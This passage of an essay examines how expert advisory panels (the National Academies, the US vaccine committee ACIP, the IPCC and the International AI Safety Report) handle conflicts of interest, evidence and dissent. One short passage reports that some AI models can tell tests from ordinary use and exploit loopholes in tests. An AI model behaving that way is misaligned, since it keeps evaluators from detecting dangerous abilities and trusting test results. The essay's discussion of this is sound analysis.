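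Two watchdog groups think these checks are weaker than they look. The public has 20 days to comment, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) complains that the Academies usually publish only a short biography of each nominee, which leaves out potential conflicts. In *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, written for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group, Goozner and Maudlin (2006) doubt that the private discussion achieves much, because members may barely know each other at a first meeting and a bias may not show until they draft recommendations.

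The Academies try to exclude people with conflicts of interest and to balance points of view. A toxicologist who has argued for ten years that a chemical is harmless has a point of view, while one who owns a large stake in the manufacturer has a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) allows someone with strong opinions to serve if new evidence could still change their mind, though the Academies may then have to add a member with contrasting views. Staff have to judge for themselves whether a person's mind is open, because no form can establish this.

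A balanced panel is also hard to define. If 95 of every 100 specialists think a vaccine is safe, a panel of five who agree and five who don't would misrepresent the field. A panel with no doubters might represent the field well enough but would be worse at testing the majority's reasons.

The IPCC and the UN's AI panel give more weight to region than the Academies do, and spread their places across countries. The Academies list geographic location as only one of several kinds of diversity to consider. They mainly advise one country's government, so they have less need to convince delegates from other countries that someone on the panel understood conditions there.

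### Conflicts of interest at the National Academies

The Academies' legal duties on conflicts of interest grew out of a dispute about laboratory animals. Animal rights groups sued because they could not get access to a committee's deliberations, and in January 1997 an appeals court ruled that the Academies fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Academies protested that this would let government officials and lobbyists compromise their independence. That December, Congress gave them separate rules, under which a person with a relevant conflict may serve only if the Academies consider the conflict unavoidable and disclose it.

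The 2021 policy bars anyone with a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Holdings of a spouse or dependent child count too, but diversified funds and any single asset worth less than $15,000 are exempt. Income has no minimum, so even a small consulting fee from an affected company disqualifies a person while the arrangement lasts. Members must disclose ties that ended within the past five years, but may still serve.

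Goozner and Maudlin checked the backgrounds of 320 people on 21 committees. Of these, 56 (18%) had a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry relevant to the topic. They classed at least 66 as pro-industry, based on their jobs, funding, writings or testimony, and only nine as close to environmental or public interest groups. The Academies had publicly disclosed the industry ties in 46% of cases.

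The Academies' own figure was far lower, at roughly one in 400. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2017 that they considered only 14 of the about 5,500 experts they used in 2016 to have a relevant conflict. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. CSPI would count a scientist whose consulting contract with a drug company ended three years earlier, but the Academies would not. CSPI also looked at a small share of the more than 500 committees that work each year, so its 18% may not hold for the rest.

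POGO's main example is a committee that Congress asked to study whether drug companies were overcharging by selling intravenous drugs in vials that were too large. Patients paid for the whole vial and nurses threw away what was left. In February 2021 the committee advised Congress not to make companies repay the cost of the waste. According to POGO, the committee's report left out current or past ties to drug companies for at least seven of its 14 members. The Academies had disclosed "unavoidable" conflicts for two more.

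The Academies have resisted some of this criticism and yielded to some of it. In early 2017 Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab, a researcher at an advocacy group, reported that six of the 20 members of a panel on genetically modified crops had undisclosed financial conflicts. The Academies first called this an unfair rejection of their "tested and trusted" policies and objected that the critics had used stricter measures than the Academies did. About a month later they agreed to review the policies and said they would name members with conflicts in the reports themselves. The 2021 policy added disclosure of past ties and relevant publications. Krimsky and Schwab had also asked the Academies to drop their $10,000 threshold for a conflict, but the new policy sets one of $15,000.

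| Issue | The Academies since 2021 | What Goozner and Maudlin wanted | What POGO wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an affected company | Disqualifying from $15,000 per asset | Any financial tie counts as a conflict | Disqualifying at any value |
| Past ties | Members disclose five years of them but may serve | Ties from the past five years count as conflicts | Ties from the past ten years are disqualifying |
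| Exceptions | Allowed if the Academies can find nobody else suitable; disclosed online and in the report | A published waiver with reasons before the first meeting | Allowed, with each tie disclosed and the reason explained |
| Balance | An appropriate range of perspectives | At most three pro-industry scientists, with at least as many who are public-health-oriented | No quota |

CSPI did not evaluate the quality of any report, so these counts don't show that any report was wrong. Its director conceded that nobody can know whether excluding people with conflicts would have improved the recommendations. The committee on drug vials may have had good reasons for its advice. Still, Goldman cites a gap between drug studies with commercial sponsors and those with nonprofit sponsors, so it is unsafe to assume that money has no effect on judgement.

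The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for a ten-year ban. A ban would exclude many of the people who know how drug companies choose a vial size, and the Academies would have to make exceptions for some of them. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers discount what they read. The 2021 policy also seems to deal with POGO's worst case, a committee member who was working as an expert witness for the drug company Merck at $875 an hour. The policy disqualifies nominees who currently do such work for an affected company, unless the Academies find the conflict unavoidable.

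### The US vaccine committee

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended which vaccines Americans should get and when. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Congress requires most private insurers to cover a vaccine free of charge if ACIP recommends it and the CDC adopts the recommendation. Medicaid, veterans' care and a programme that buys vaccines for children also depend on the committee's lists.

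On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee, calling it a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". According to *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026), however, the members had disclosed their interests in detail. Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later and added others over the following months. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, on the grounds that they belonged to special interest groups.

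The new committee soon changed its predecessor's advice. In June it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative. In September it stopped recommending routine Covid-19 vaccination and left the decision to patients and their doctors. It also voted against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B, including at birth, if the mother tests negative for the virus.

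The CDC made the largest change without consulting ACIP. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the health department to evaluate other countries' vaccine schedules and "better align" the US one with them. The order was based on the assumption that the US schedule was the one that had to change. On 5 January 2026, after talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11. Comparing the number of vaccines each country recommends can show that the US recommends more, but not whether American children would be better off with fewer.

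The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, at first over an order on Covid-19 vaccines and later also over the committee. In August the Academy published its own schedule. Kennedy replied that the federal vaccine injury law did not protect doctors from liability if their recommendations differed from the CDC's. Mediafax's *Modificările programului de vaccinare din SUA au fost blocate de instanță*, citing Reuters, reports that about 30 states, counting Washington DC, announced that they would follow the pediatricians on childhood vaccines. Parents now had two expert schedules and, like Goldman's novice, no easy way to judge between them.

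On 16 March 2026 the federal judge Brian Murphy held in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the medical groups were likely to win. The CDC could not change the schedule without involving ACIP, because Congress had written the committee into several laws. Kennedy had also replaced the members without the screening the government had used for decades. The judge thought that only six of the 15 people then on the committee seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended the new schedule, 13 of the appointments and the new committee's votes until the court could decide the case in full.

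Retsef Levi, one of the new members, asked how a judge could think himself qualified to assess them, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, which comes from a group that has tried to join the case. The question is fair, because a judge is a novice too, but Murphy didn't have to decide whether any vaccine works. He compared the members' careers with the committee's subject, which an outsider can do.

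A better argument for the government is precedent. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Malone and Malone, points out that in 2021 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden dismissed everyone on two scientific committees, and that a court rejected the resulting challenge over balance. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees. The precedent makes it hard to argue that dismissing a whole committee is improper in itself, but it is a weaker answer to the judge's complaint about what the replacements knew.

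The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). In mid-November the appeal was still pending, and ACIP had not met since December 2025 and had cancelled three meetings. The CDC asked for new nominations on 30 October, and the next meeting is due on 24–26 February 2027, according to *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* by Jaxen, a commentator who opposes the court's order.

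Some patients are already paying for new vaccines themselves because recommendations from the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) are delayed. One man paid $40 for a flu vaccine that regulators approved in August 2026, because his insurer would not cover it without ACIP's recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* explains that if ACIP recommends a new vaccine in 2027, many insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029, though they can choose to cover it sooner.

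### How to tell that a panel was picked for its answer

An outsider can't see why an official chose a panel, but can check the panel's task, which is usually public, before it reports. An order to "better align" one schedule with others, for example, presupposes that the schedule should be closer to them. The outsider can also look for options the task leaves out, such as moving people away from the barrier, and ask who would not have wanted them considered.

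Dismissing a whole committee is weak evidence, since administrations of both parties have done it. The speed of replacement is stronger evidence. Kennedy made his first appointments two days after the dismissals, while the Academies give the public 20 days just to comment on proposed members. Officials have to move fast in an emergency, as British ministers did when they convened SAGE, but nothing about the vaccine schedule in June 2025 required a new committee that week.

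The members' careers and earlier publications are easy to look up. Readers can use them to check whether anyone on the panel has worked on each part of the task, and whether nearly all the members had taken the same side before they were appointed. The panel's views should be compared with those of the field, because even a panel chosen fairly would mostly agree on a question that most specialists consider settled. Krimsky and Schwab found that nobody on the modified crops panel had significant ties to groups sceptical of such crops, which would be more worrying if that scepticism were common among the relevant researchers. The US Energy Department's 2025 climate working group was much less representative of its field, since all five members were known for disputing mainstream climate science.

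Officials who choose experts for the answer they are likely to give may also apply conflict-of-interest rules unevenly. Kennedy said he dismissed the vaccine committee because of its ties to industry. In September 2026 he named eight people to another health panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which influences what insurers must cover. Four of them received waivers to keep shares in large drug and health companies, according to *Half of Kennedy's Appointees to Panel Can Keep Drug Stocks*, Cronin's summary of New York Times reporting. Candidates were previously expected to sell such shares or turn down the post. In 2004 congressional auditors found that several agencies had avoided conflict rules by calling their advisers "representatives" of a group, a category the rules did not cover.

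Finally, an outsider can compare the decisions an official refers to the panel with those he makes alone. Kennedy changed the advice on Covid-19 vaccines in May 2025 without consulting ACIP, two weeks before he dismissed its members. The CDC also did not consult the new members he had chosen when it cut the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026.

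## Deciding what counts as evidence

Once a panel has its task and its members, it has to decide what to accept as evidence. Suppose that a week before the flood barrier panel finishes, three glaciologists post a paper online, not yet reviewed by any journal, claiming that the ice is melting twice as fast as anyone thought. The minister may raise the barrier decades too soon if the panel relies on the paper and it turns out to be wrong, but if the panel ignores it and it is right, her report will already be out of date when she receives it.

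### The IPCC's rules

Each IPCC working group sets a cut-off date when it starts work, and its authors may use a journal paper only if it was accepted by that date. In the sixth assessment, these dates fell one to three months before the authors finished the final draft, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). In the fifth, the cut-off for Working Group I was 15 March 2013, as Hicks and Ward note, and governments approved the group's summary that September.

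Under the IPCC's rules (2018), authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work, meaning papers that other specialists have checked for a journal. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but they must then take extra care to check the quality themselves. A city that has run a flood barrier for thirty years, for example, may have described its experience only in an engineer's report. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and the rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications altogether, even those from eminent scientists.

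*Peer Review*, a 2022 chapter on how the IPCC uses peer review, notes that the quality of review varies and that journals share no universal rules for it. IPCC authors are therefore supposed to judge each paper again themselves, even if a journal has accepted it.

Readers must also be able to trace each statement to its source. IPCC authors cite their sources in the text and list them at the end of the chapter. If a source isn't publicly available, they send a copy to the working group's support staff, and any reviewer may ask to see it. The IPCC's secretariat keeps the copy after publication, in case someone later suspects an error.

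These duties are hard to carry out at the IPCC's scale. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, count 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments in the sixth assessment. The IPCC calls the 66,000 "sources", and they include reports that no journal reviewed. It counted 199,637 comments on the three working group reports and 6,841 on the Synthesis Report, which combines them. Authors must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing. For the working groups, that came to about 186,000 answers, or nearly 240 per author if shared equally.

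### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 chapter on Asia said that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two claims contradict each other, and the second is also impossible because the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

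Banerjee and Collins traced both claims in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (2010). The areas came from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. His figures were for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and he gave the year as 2350. In April 1999, Mridula Chettri cited his paper in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* but applied his figures to the Himalayas and gave the year as 2035.

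Chettri also attributed the claim that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 to a study by the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The study's only named author was the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. He never published it, and it contains nothing like the sentence she quoted. Banerjee and Collins suspect she took the date from an interview with Hasnain, who has since disowned it.

The IPCC seems to have copied Chettri's article almost word for word, including a table with a mistake in it. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year. Both tables give 135 metres a year, which is the result of dividing by 21 years instead of 121.

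But the authors cited a different source, a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF did the division correctly and did not mention 500,000 square kilometres. It took the 2035 date from a 1999 New Scientist article by Fred Pearce, who had interviewed Hasnain and read Chettri's article. An official who looked up the date would have found it in two magazines and a WWF report, but these were not independent sources, because all three relied on Hasnain.

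The paragraph then went through two rounds of review. No expert questioned the date in the first draft. One reviewer gave no reason for asking the authors to remove the table, and they dismissed the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment". The second draft drew twelve comments from experts and four from governments. The reviewer David Saltz noticed that the two sentences contradicted each other. Another pointed out that a table of Himalayan glaciers can't show that they are retreating faster than glaciers elsewhere. Japan's government twice questioned how probable the melting was, and the authors added the word "likely" to one sentence but did not change the other. They replied to eight comments that they had revised the text, but in five cases they had changed nothing.

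One reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, so the authors added two, including the WWF report. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, confirmed that this citation appears in neither of the drafts reviewers saw. The review therefore made the paragraph look better supported without making it more accurate, and no outside expert had a chance to check the new source.

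Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and lead author in Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006. The Asia chapter could have used his working group's detailed section on the world's glaciers.

The Canadian geographer Graham Cogley was among the first to investigate the claim, and in late 2009 he apparently got Kaser to scan Hasnain's unpublished study and put it online. The Sunday Times took up the story in January 2010. The IPCC announced on 18 January that it would look into the matter, and it later withdrew the paragraph (Hood, 2010). By then the date had been in print for nearly three years. It had never reached the summary for policymakers, which is some evidence that fewer errors survive in the parts of the report that people read more closely.

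### What the 2010 review changed

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC works. The council's committee heard from more than 400 people and reported at the end of August. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), covers only the IPCC's procedures, not climate science.

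The committee thought the rapid growth of climate science had made the IPCC's task more complicated. About 5,000 relevant papers appeared in 1991–1995, and about 19,000 in 2001–2005. Between the first and fourth assessments, the number of authors tripled and the reports became four times as long, but the IPCC's management hardly changed. Working Groups II and III also depended more on sources outside the journals than Working Group I did, so their authors had to check more material that journal reviewers had not.

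The committee thought the authors had failed to examine the existing literature on the glaciers or act on review comments, according to the Deccan Herald (2010). *IPCC in for change of climate*, in Down To Earth, the magazine that had printed the wrong date in 1999, reports that the committee put most of the blame on the handling of comments. The committee also criticised how governments review drafts, according to The Hindu. Its chair, Harold Shapiro, admitted that the errors "did dent the credibility of the process".

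The IPCC changed its rules over the next two years. In May 2011 it adopted a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors in published reports. At a November meeting in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) revised how experts review drafts and how governments approve summaries. Its annex on sources, which had covered only unpublished and non-peer-reviewed material, now covers all literature.

These rules would have stopped the IPCC authors from citing Chettri's article, because it appeared in a magazine. They would not have ruled out the WWF report, since authors may still use reports by outside organisations if they check them. The new rules also rely on the same people as the old ones. The earlier procedures set out steps for using such sources, and the IPCC has acknowledged that its authors didn't follow them when writing the paragraph. If authors mishandled only one in a thousand comments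 on the sixth assessment, that would still be about 200.

The IPCC's openness may be a better safeguard than its rules on sources. It publishes its drafts, the review comments and the authors' answers along with the final report, and Banerjee and Collins used these to show what had gone wrong with the glacier claim. But readers can only check this material after publication, and it took nearly three years for anyone to do so publicly in that case.

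### AI research before peer review

Research on AI moves too fast for the IPCC's approach. A journal may take a year to review a study of an AI system, and by then the company has often replaced the system. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues therefore cite evidence that no journal has checked, including many preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, and system cards, in which a company describes a new model and the tests it ran on it.

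The writers mark a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Of the first 40 references, which mostly document particular AI systems, 31 have one. The asterisk shows who may have an interest in a result, but not whether anyone has checked it. A preprint by university researchers has no asterisk, even though a company's paper in a leading journal gets one. The marking also has gaps. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google.

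The International AI Safety Report 2026 draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it excludes tests that companies keep private. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, which decide what tests to publish, have reasons to withhold important information. Published tests can also mislead, because some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use and some find loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. Peer review would not solve this problem, because a journal's reviewers see only the results that the researchers saw.

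Officials then have to decide what to do with such evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be harmed in the meantime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same problem in its first report. AI companies have faced it too. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

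The dilemma is less severe for a measure that a government can easily reverse. Governments can also actively seek evidence, for example by requiring companies to report incidents, so that the next assessment has more evidence to draw on.

### Key Updates and a finding that dated quickly

The first full edition came out in January 2025. In October, the report's writers published a short "Key Update" on what AI systems could do, arguing that the field was "advancing far too fast" for a single annual report to keep up, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A second update, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk (Bengio, 2025). In a press release carried by AAP, Bengio said the aim was to keep decision makers up to date until the next full edition.

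The second update reached officials only ten weeks before the full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Updates would have been more useful after that date, as the evidence in the full edition aged, but there don't seem to have been any more. In June 2026 Australia's Department of Industry still described the November paper as the second of two, and by December 2026 there appeared to be no announcement of another update or a third edition.

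The 2026 edition's findings on programming show how much can change in that time. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report gave a higher figure, "multiple hours", when it announced the edition, probably because it counted tasks that agents complete only some of the time.

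METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 8 May 2026, 94 days after the report came out, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about three times as long. METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not tell how far above that the new model might be.

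The report's forecast also became outdated. According to a Romanian summary by Antena 3, the report cites a study finding that the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If agents could manage half-hour tasks in late 2025, they would reach four-hour tasks in the second half of 2027 at the slower rate, but around the end of 2026 at the faster one. At the faster rate, an official who had planned a training programme or a new rule for late 2027 would be more than half a year late.

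Only part of this error comes from the cut-off. The seven-month figure is an average since 2019, and progress had already sped up in 2024. The writers could have used the faster recent trend without any new data, at the risk of mistaking a short burst for a lasting change.

### Cut-offs, updates and confidential data

An assessment body can make its reports less out of date by moving the cut-off date for evidence closer to publication, issuing updates between reports, or asking companies for unpublished data.

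| Choice | Reliability | Speed | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cut-off | Outside reviewers have time to check every source | Slow; the newest results wait for the next report | High, if the sources are public |
| Late cut-off | Some sources may enter after the last expert review | Faster by a few months | High, but readers may be the first outsiders to check a source |
| Rolling updates | Less time for review, and more chances for an error | New findings can reach officials within weeks | High, if each update shows what it replaces |
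| Confidential company data | Better if the body sees unflattering tests, worse if the company picks what to show | Fastest; the body need not wait for publication | Low; readers can't check the evidence |

For sea-level rise, an early cut-off does little harm, because six months of new papers rarely change the estimate much. Adding a source late can lead to mistakes, as the glacier error shows. The IPCC could reduce that risk by sending any source added after the second draft to at least one outside expert, which would take days rather than months.

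AI assessments need more frequent updates, but not on every topic. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete changes within months, while companies' reasons for keeping information private probably don't. A body could publish a full report every year or two and, in between, update only the few figures that date quickly. The UN panel plans something similar, with short briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports. Older bodies are less able to do this. The IPCC's technical papers may use only material from its earlier assessments, and the National Academies don't revise a report after publishing it.

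Whether to accept confidential data is the hardest choice, because such data could help most where published evidence is weakest. If a company has tested whether its model helps novices make a weapon, a panel that sees the full results can judge the danger better than one that sees only a paragraph in a system card. But the company may show only the tests that went well, and an outsider trying to trace a claim to its source, as Cogley did with the 2035 date, would have nothing to look up.

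The IPCC compromises on unpublished sources by letting authors use them if the secretariat keeps a copy and reviewers can see them on request. An AI panel could apply the same rule to company tests and bind reviewers to secrecy where publishing the details would help someone build a weapon. Some companies would refuse, and the panel could then name them and list the tests it had asked to see.

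## Reaching an agreed judgement and recording dissent

Once the flood barrier panel has settled which studies to use, its members still have to summarise them in a sentence for the minister. The evidence alone doesn't determine what that sentence should say. In an experiment that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, Hulme cites the experiment to argue that qualified people who see the same evidence can reach different conclusions.

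### From conflicting studies to one statement

Suppose each of the panel's five members privately estimates the chance that, by 2070, the sea will rise more than the barrier can handle. Their estimates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 30%.

Most panels would talk until they found wording that nobody opposed. Here that would probably be "about one in twenty", perhaps with a note that some studies give higher figures. The member who said 30% may have changed her mind, or she may only have agreed to let the sentence stand. Hulme cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who separates what a group believes collectively from what its members believe individually. This separation makes agreement easier to reach, but the minister can't tell how many members would have written the sentence themselves.

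Structured expert elicitation keeps the individual answers. An organiser questions each expert separately, asks for a range or a probability, and combines the replies by a rule chosen in advance. The simplest rule gives everyone equal weight. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, such as how much ice a particular glacier lost in a given year. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their 90% ranges about nine times in ten and those ranges are narrow enough to be useful. If the member who said 30% did best on the test and got half the total weight, and the other four shared the rest equally, the panel's answer would be more than three times the consensus figure.

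| Method | What the minister would read |
|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | About one in twenty |
| Elicitation, equal weights | 8.6%, or about one in twelve |
| Elicitation, half the weight on the best-tested expert | 16.6%, or about one in six |
| Vote on whether the risk is below 10% | Yes, by 4 to 1 |
| Consensus with a minority statement | About one in twenty, with one member's reasons for saying 30% |

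The five experts hold the same opinions in every row. A minister who gets only the final figure therefore needs to know how the panel arrived at it.

The IPCC's chapter teams mostly rely on discussion, and express any remaining doubt through ranges and statements of confidence. The IPCC's procedures also permit a formal minority report on a summary for policymakers, but Hulme notes that this rarely happens. Before the sixth assessment, the guidance for authors was to seek the "full range of views", but it did not explain exactly what that meant or how to do it.

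National Academies committees aim for consensus too, but a member who can't accept part of a report may publish a dissent with it. In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, most of the committee concluded that making cars smaller and lighter had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that nobody could measure the effect with reasonable certainty. Congress could read both the estimate and the case against it, and could see that the dissent had not persuaded most of the committee.

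Some US advisory committees vote, as the vaccine committee did when it split 8 to 3 over hepatitis B. Votes suit a committee that must say yes or no by the end of a meeting. They are less useful for estimating a quantity, because a member who thinks the risk is 9% votes the same way as one who thinks it is 1%. Britain's SAGE worked towards a shared view under its chair. During the pandemic, its modelling group combined several teams' estimates of how fast the virus was spreading into a single range. Assessment bodies seldom run formal elicitations, but they may cite those published by other researchers.

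### The 1956 radiation panel

In the mid-1950s, as people worried about fallout from nuclear tests, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Its genetics panel had to advise how much radiation people could safely receive before having children. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, the panel's most persistent critic, writes in *LNTgate* (2016) that 13 of its 17 members were nationally recognised experts in radiation genetics.

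In February 1956 one of the members, Tracy Sonneborn, read out a statement that mutations rise in proportion to the radiation dose, however small, and that the damage accumulates and never heals. None of the others objected to this linear rule, which replaced the older assumption that radiation does no harm below a threshold dose.

They did argue about how to measure the harm. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted to use genetic load, the argument that each harmful mutation eventually causes about one death or one failure to reproduce, so the number of mutations gives the total damage. James Crow, another geneticist, later recalled that many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, a history of the dispute, they compromised by including the genetic load argument in the report but not relying on it alone, so Muller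 and his rival Theodosius Dobzhansky could both sign.

Members also estimated how many children in later generations would suffer from mutations caused by radiation. They had hoped for close agreement, but Calabrese's *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* calls the estimates "wildly divergent". He writes that members thought publishing the figures would undercut their advice by drawing attention to their uncertainty, and that their technical paper in *Science* omitted and misrepresented key findings as a result. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty writes that the panel's scientists had to balance reaching a consensus against reporting accurately how much they disagreed, while worrying about their credibility and authority.

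The members could agree on advice despite their differing estimates because the linear rule treats harm as proportional to dose. Under that rule, halving the dose halves the harm, whether the starting figure is 1,000 affected children or 100,000 (both invented figures). But a government needs to know the figure when protection costs money. A billion-dollar programme that halved the dose would cost $2 million for each child spared under the low estimate and $20,000 under the high one. The panel advised that people's reproductive organs should receive an average of no more than 10 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure, in the first 30 years of life. The Academy kept that limit in 1960, according to *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of a hearing.

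Calabrese accuses the panel of falsifying the research record and blames it for the worldwide adoption of the linear rule. Jan Beyea replied in 2016 that the panel was not biased, that it had little influence on later committees, and that regulators would have adopted the linear rule anyway. Calabrese rejected all of this. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on doses, though he says they did not fund the paper on the estimates. The withheld figures do not fully support his charge, since experts may disagree widely about how much harm a dose does without any of them thinking it does none. But officials should have seen how widely the estimates varied, even if the linear rule was right.

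Data from Japan couldn't have settled the matter. Researchers there reported in 1956 finding no conspicuous genetic effects in the children of atomic bomb survivors. According to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, Muller had expected this because he thought any effect would be too small for such a study to detect.

Most Americans heard about the panel's work through a separate report to the public, which the Academy sent to every public library. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes letters in which four members complained that the panel had never approved this report. An editor at *Scientific American* had written it, and the panel's chair, the mathematician Warren Weaver, accepted it in haste, probably because the Academy wanted to publish on the same day as a British report. Muller called the public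 report's claim that human mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful" an "unpardonable overstatement".

The four wrote these letters in February 1960, after an Academy official copied passages from the public report into the draft of the next one. They got the draft corrected, but the panel did not correct the original. Calabrese and Giordano wonder whether the members kept quiet because of money, though they admit that this is speculation. Weaver also worked for the Rockefeller Foundation and had promised to seek more funding for genetics if the panel made a good case for it.

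In December 1958 William Russell, a panel member, reported that reproductive cells in mice can repair some mutations when the radiation arrives slowly. This cast doubt on a belief that nobody had questioned in 1956. Publishing the members' estimates would have shown readers how uncertain the amount of harm was, but would not have warned them of this mistake, because the members shared it.

### The 2007 sea-level range

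In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The range covered the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of ice, but it left out future rapid changes in ice flow. Floating ice holds back the glaciers behind it, so glaciers that end in the sea can speed up when that ice thins or breaks. Models at the time reproduced this badly, and the authors had not agreed on how much to add.

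The authors did mention the omission in a note next to the figures, and they explained in the text that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the faster flow grew in step with temperature. They also said they could not rule out larger rises, and declined to give an upper bound. But an official who looked only at the numbers would naturally have taken 59 cm as the maximum. The danger also seemed to have shrunk, because the range in the IPCC's previous report had gone up to 88 cm.

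Some scientists thought the range was far too low. Before the summary came out, the meteorologist Bob Correll warned that a figure below one metre would misrepresent what was known, according to Angus (2007). The climatologist James Hansen thought unchecked emissions would almost certainly raise the sea by metres within about a century. He blamed "scientific reticence" (Hansen 2007), a caution that serves researchers well in ordinary work but could "lock in future disasters" if ice sheets are unstable.

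In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the outcomes it expected, and that the numbers then became anchored in policymakers' minds. They argued that because governments already accepted the basic science, they now needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or play down. Michael Oppenheimer was a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum.

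Letters in *Science* the following January called several of these statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk (India Environment Portal, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). The letters had a point, because the IPCC had refused to give an upper bound it couldn't defend. But it had put the numbers in a table and described the largest danger in words, and numbers are easier to copy into a plan. Planners in a city whose barrier could cope with 66 cm might have concluded that the city was safe for the century.

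The IPCC's next two reports included the faster ice flow, and their authors took more care over what might lie above the range.

| IPCC report | Projected rise across emissions scenarios | Rapid ice flow | What the authors wrote about larger rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by the 2090s | Left out | Possible, but no upper bound given |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm by 2081–2100 | Included | Collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre |
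| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | Included | A rise approaching 2 m by 2100 can't be ruled out with very high emissions |

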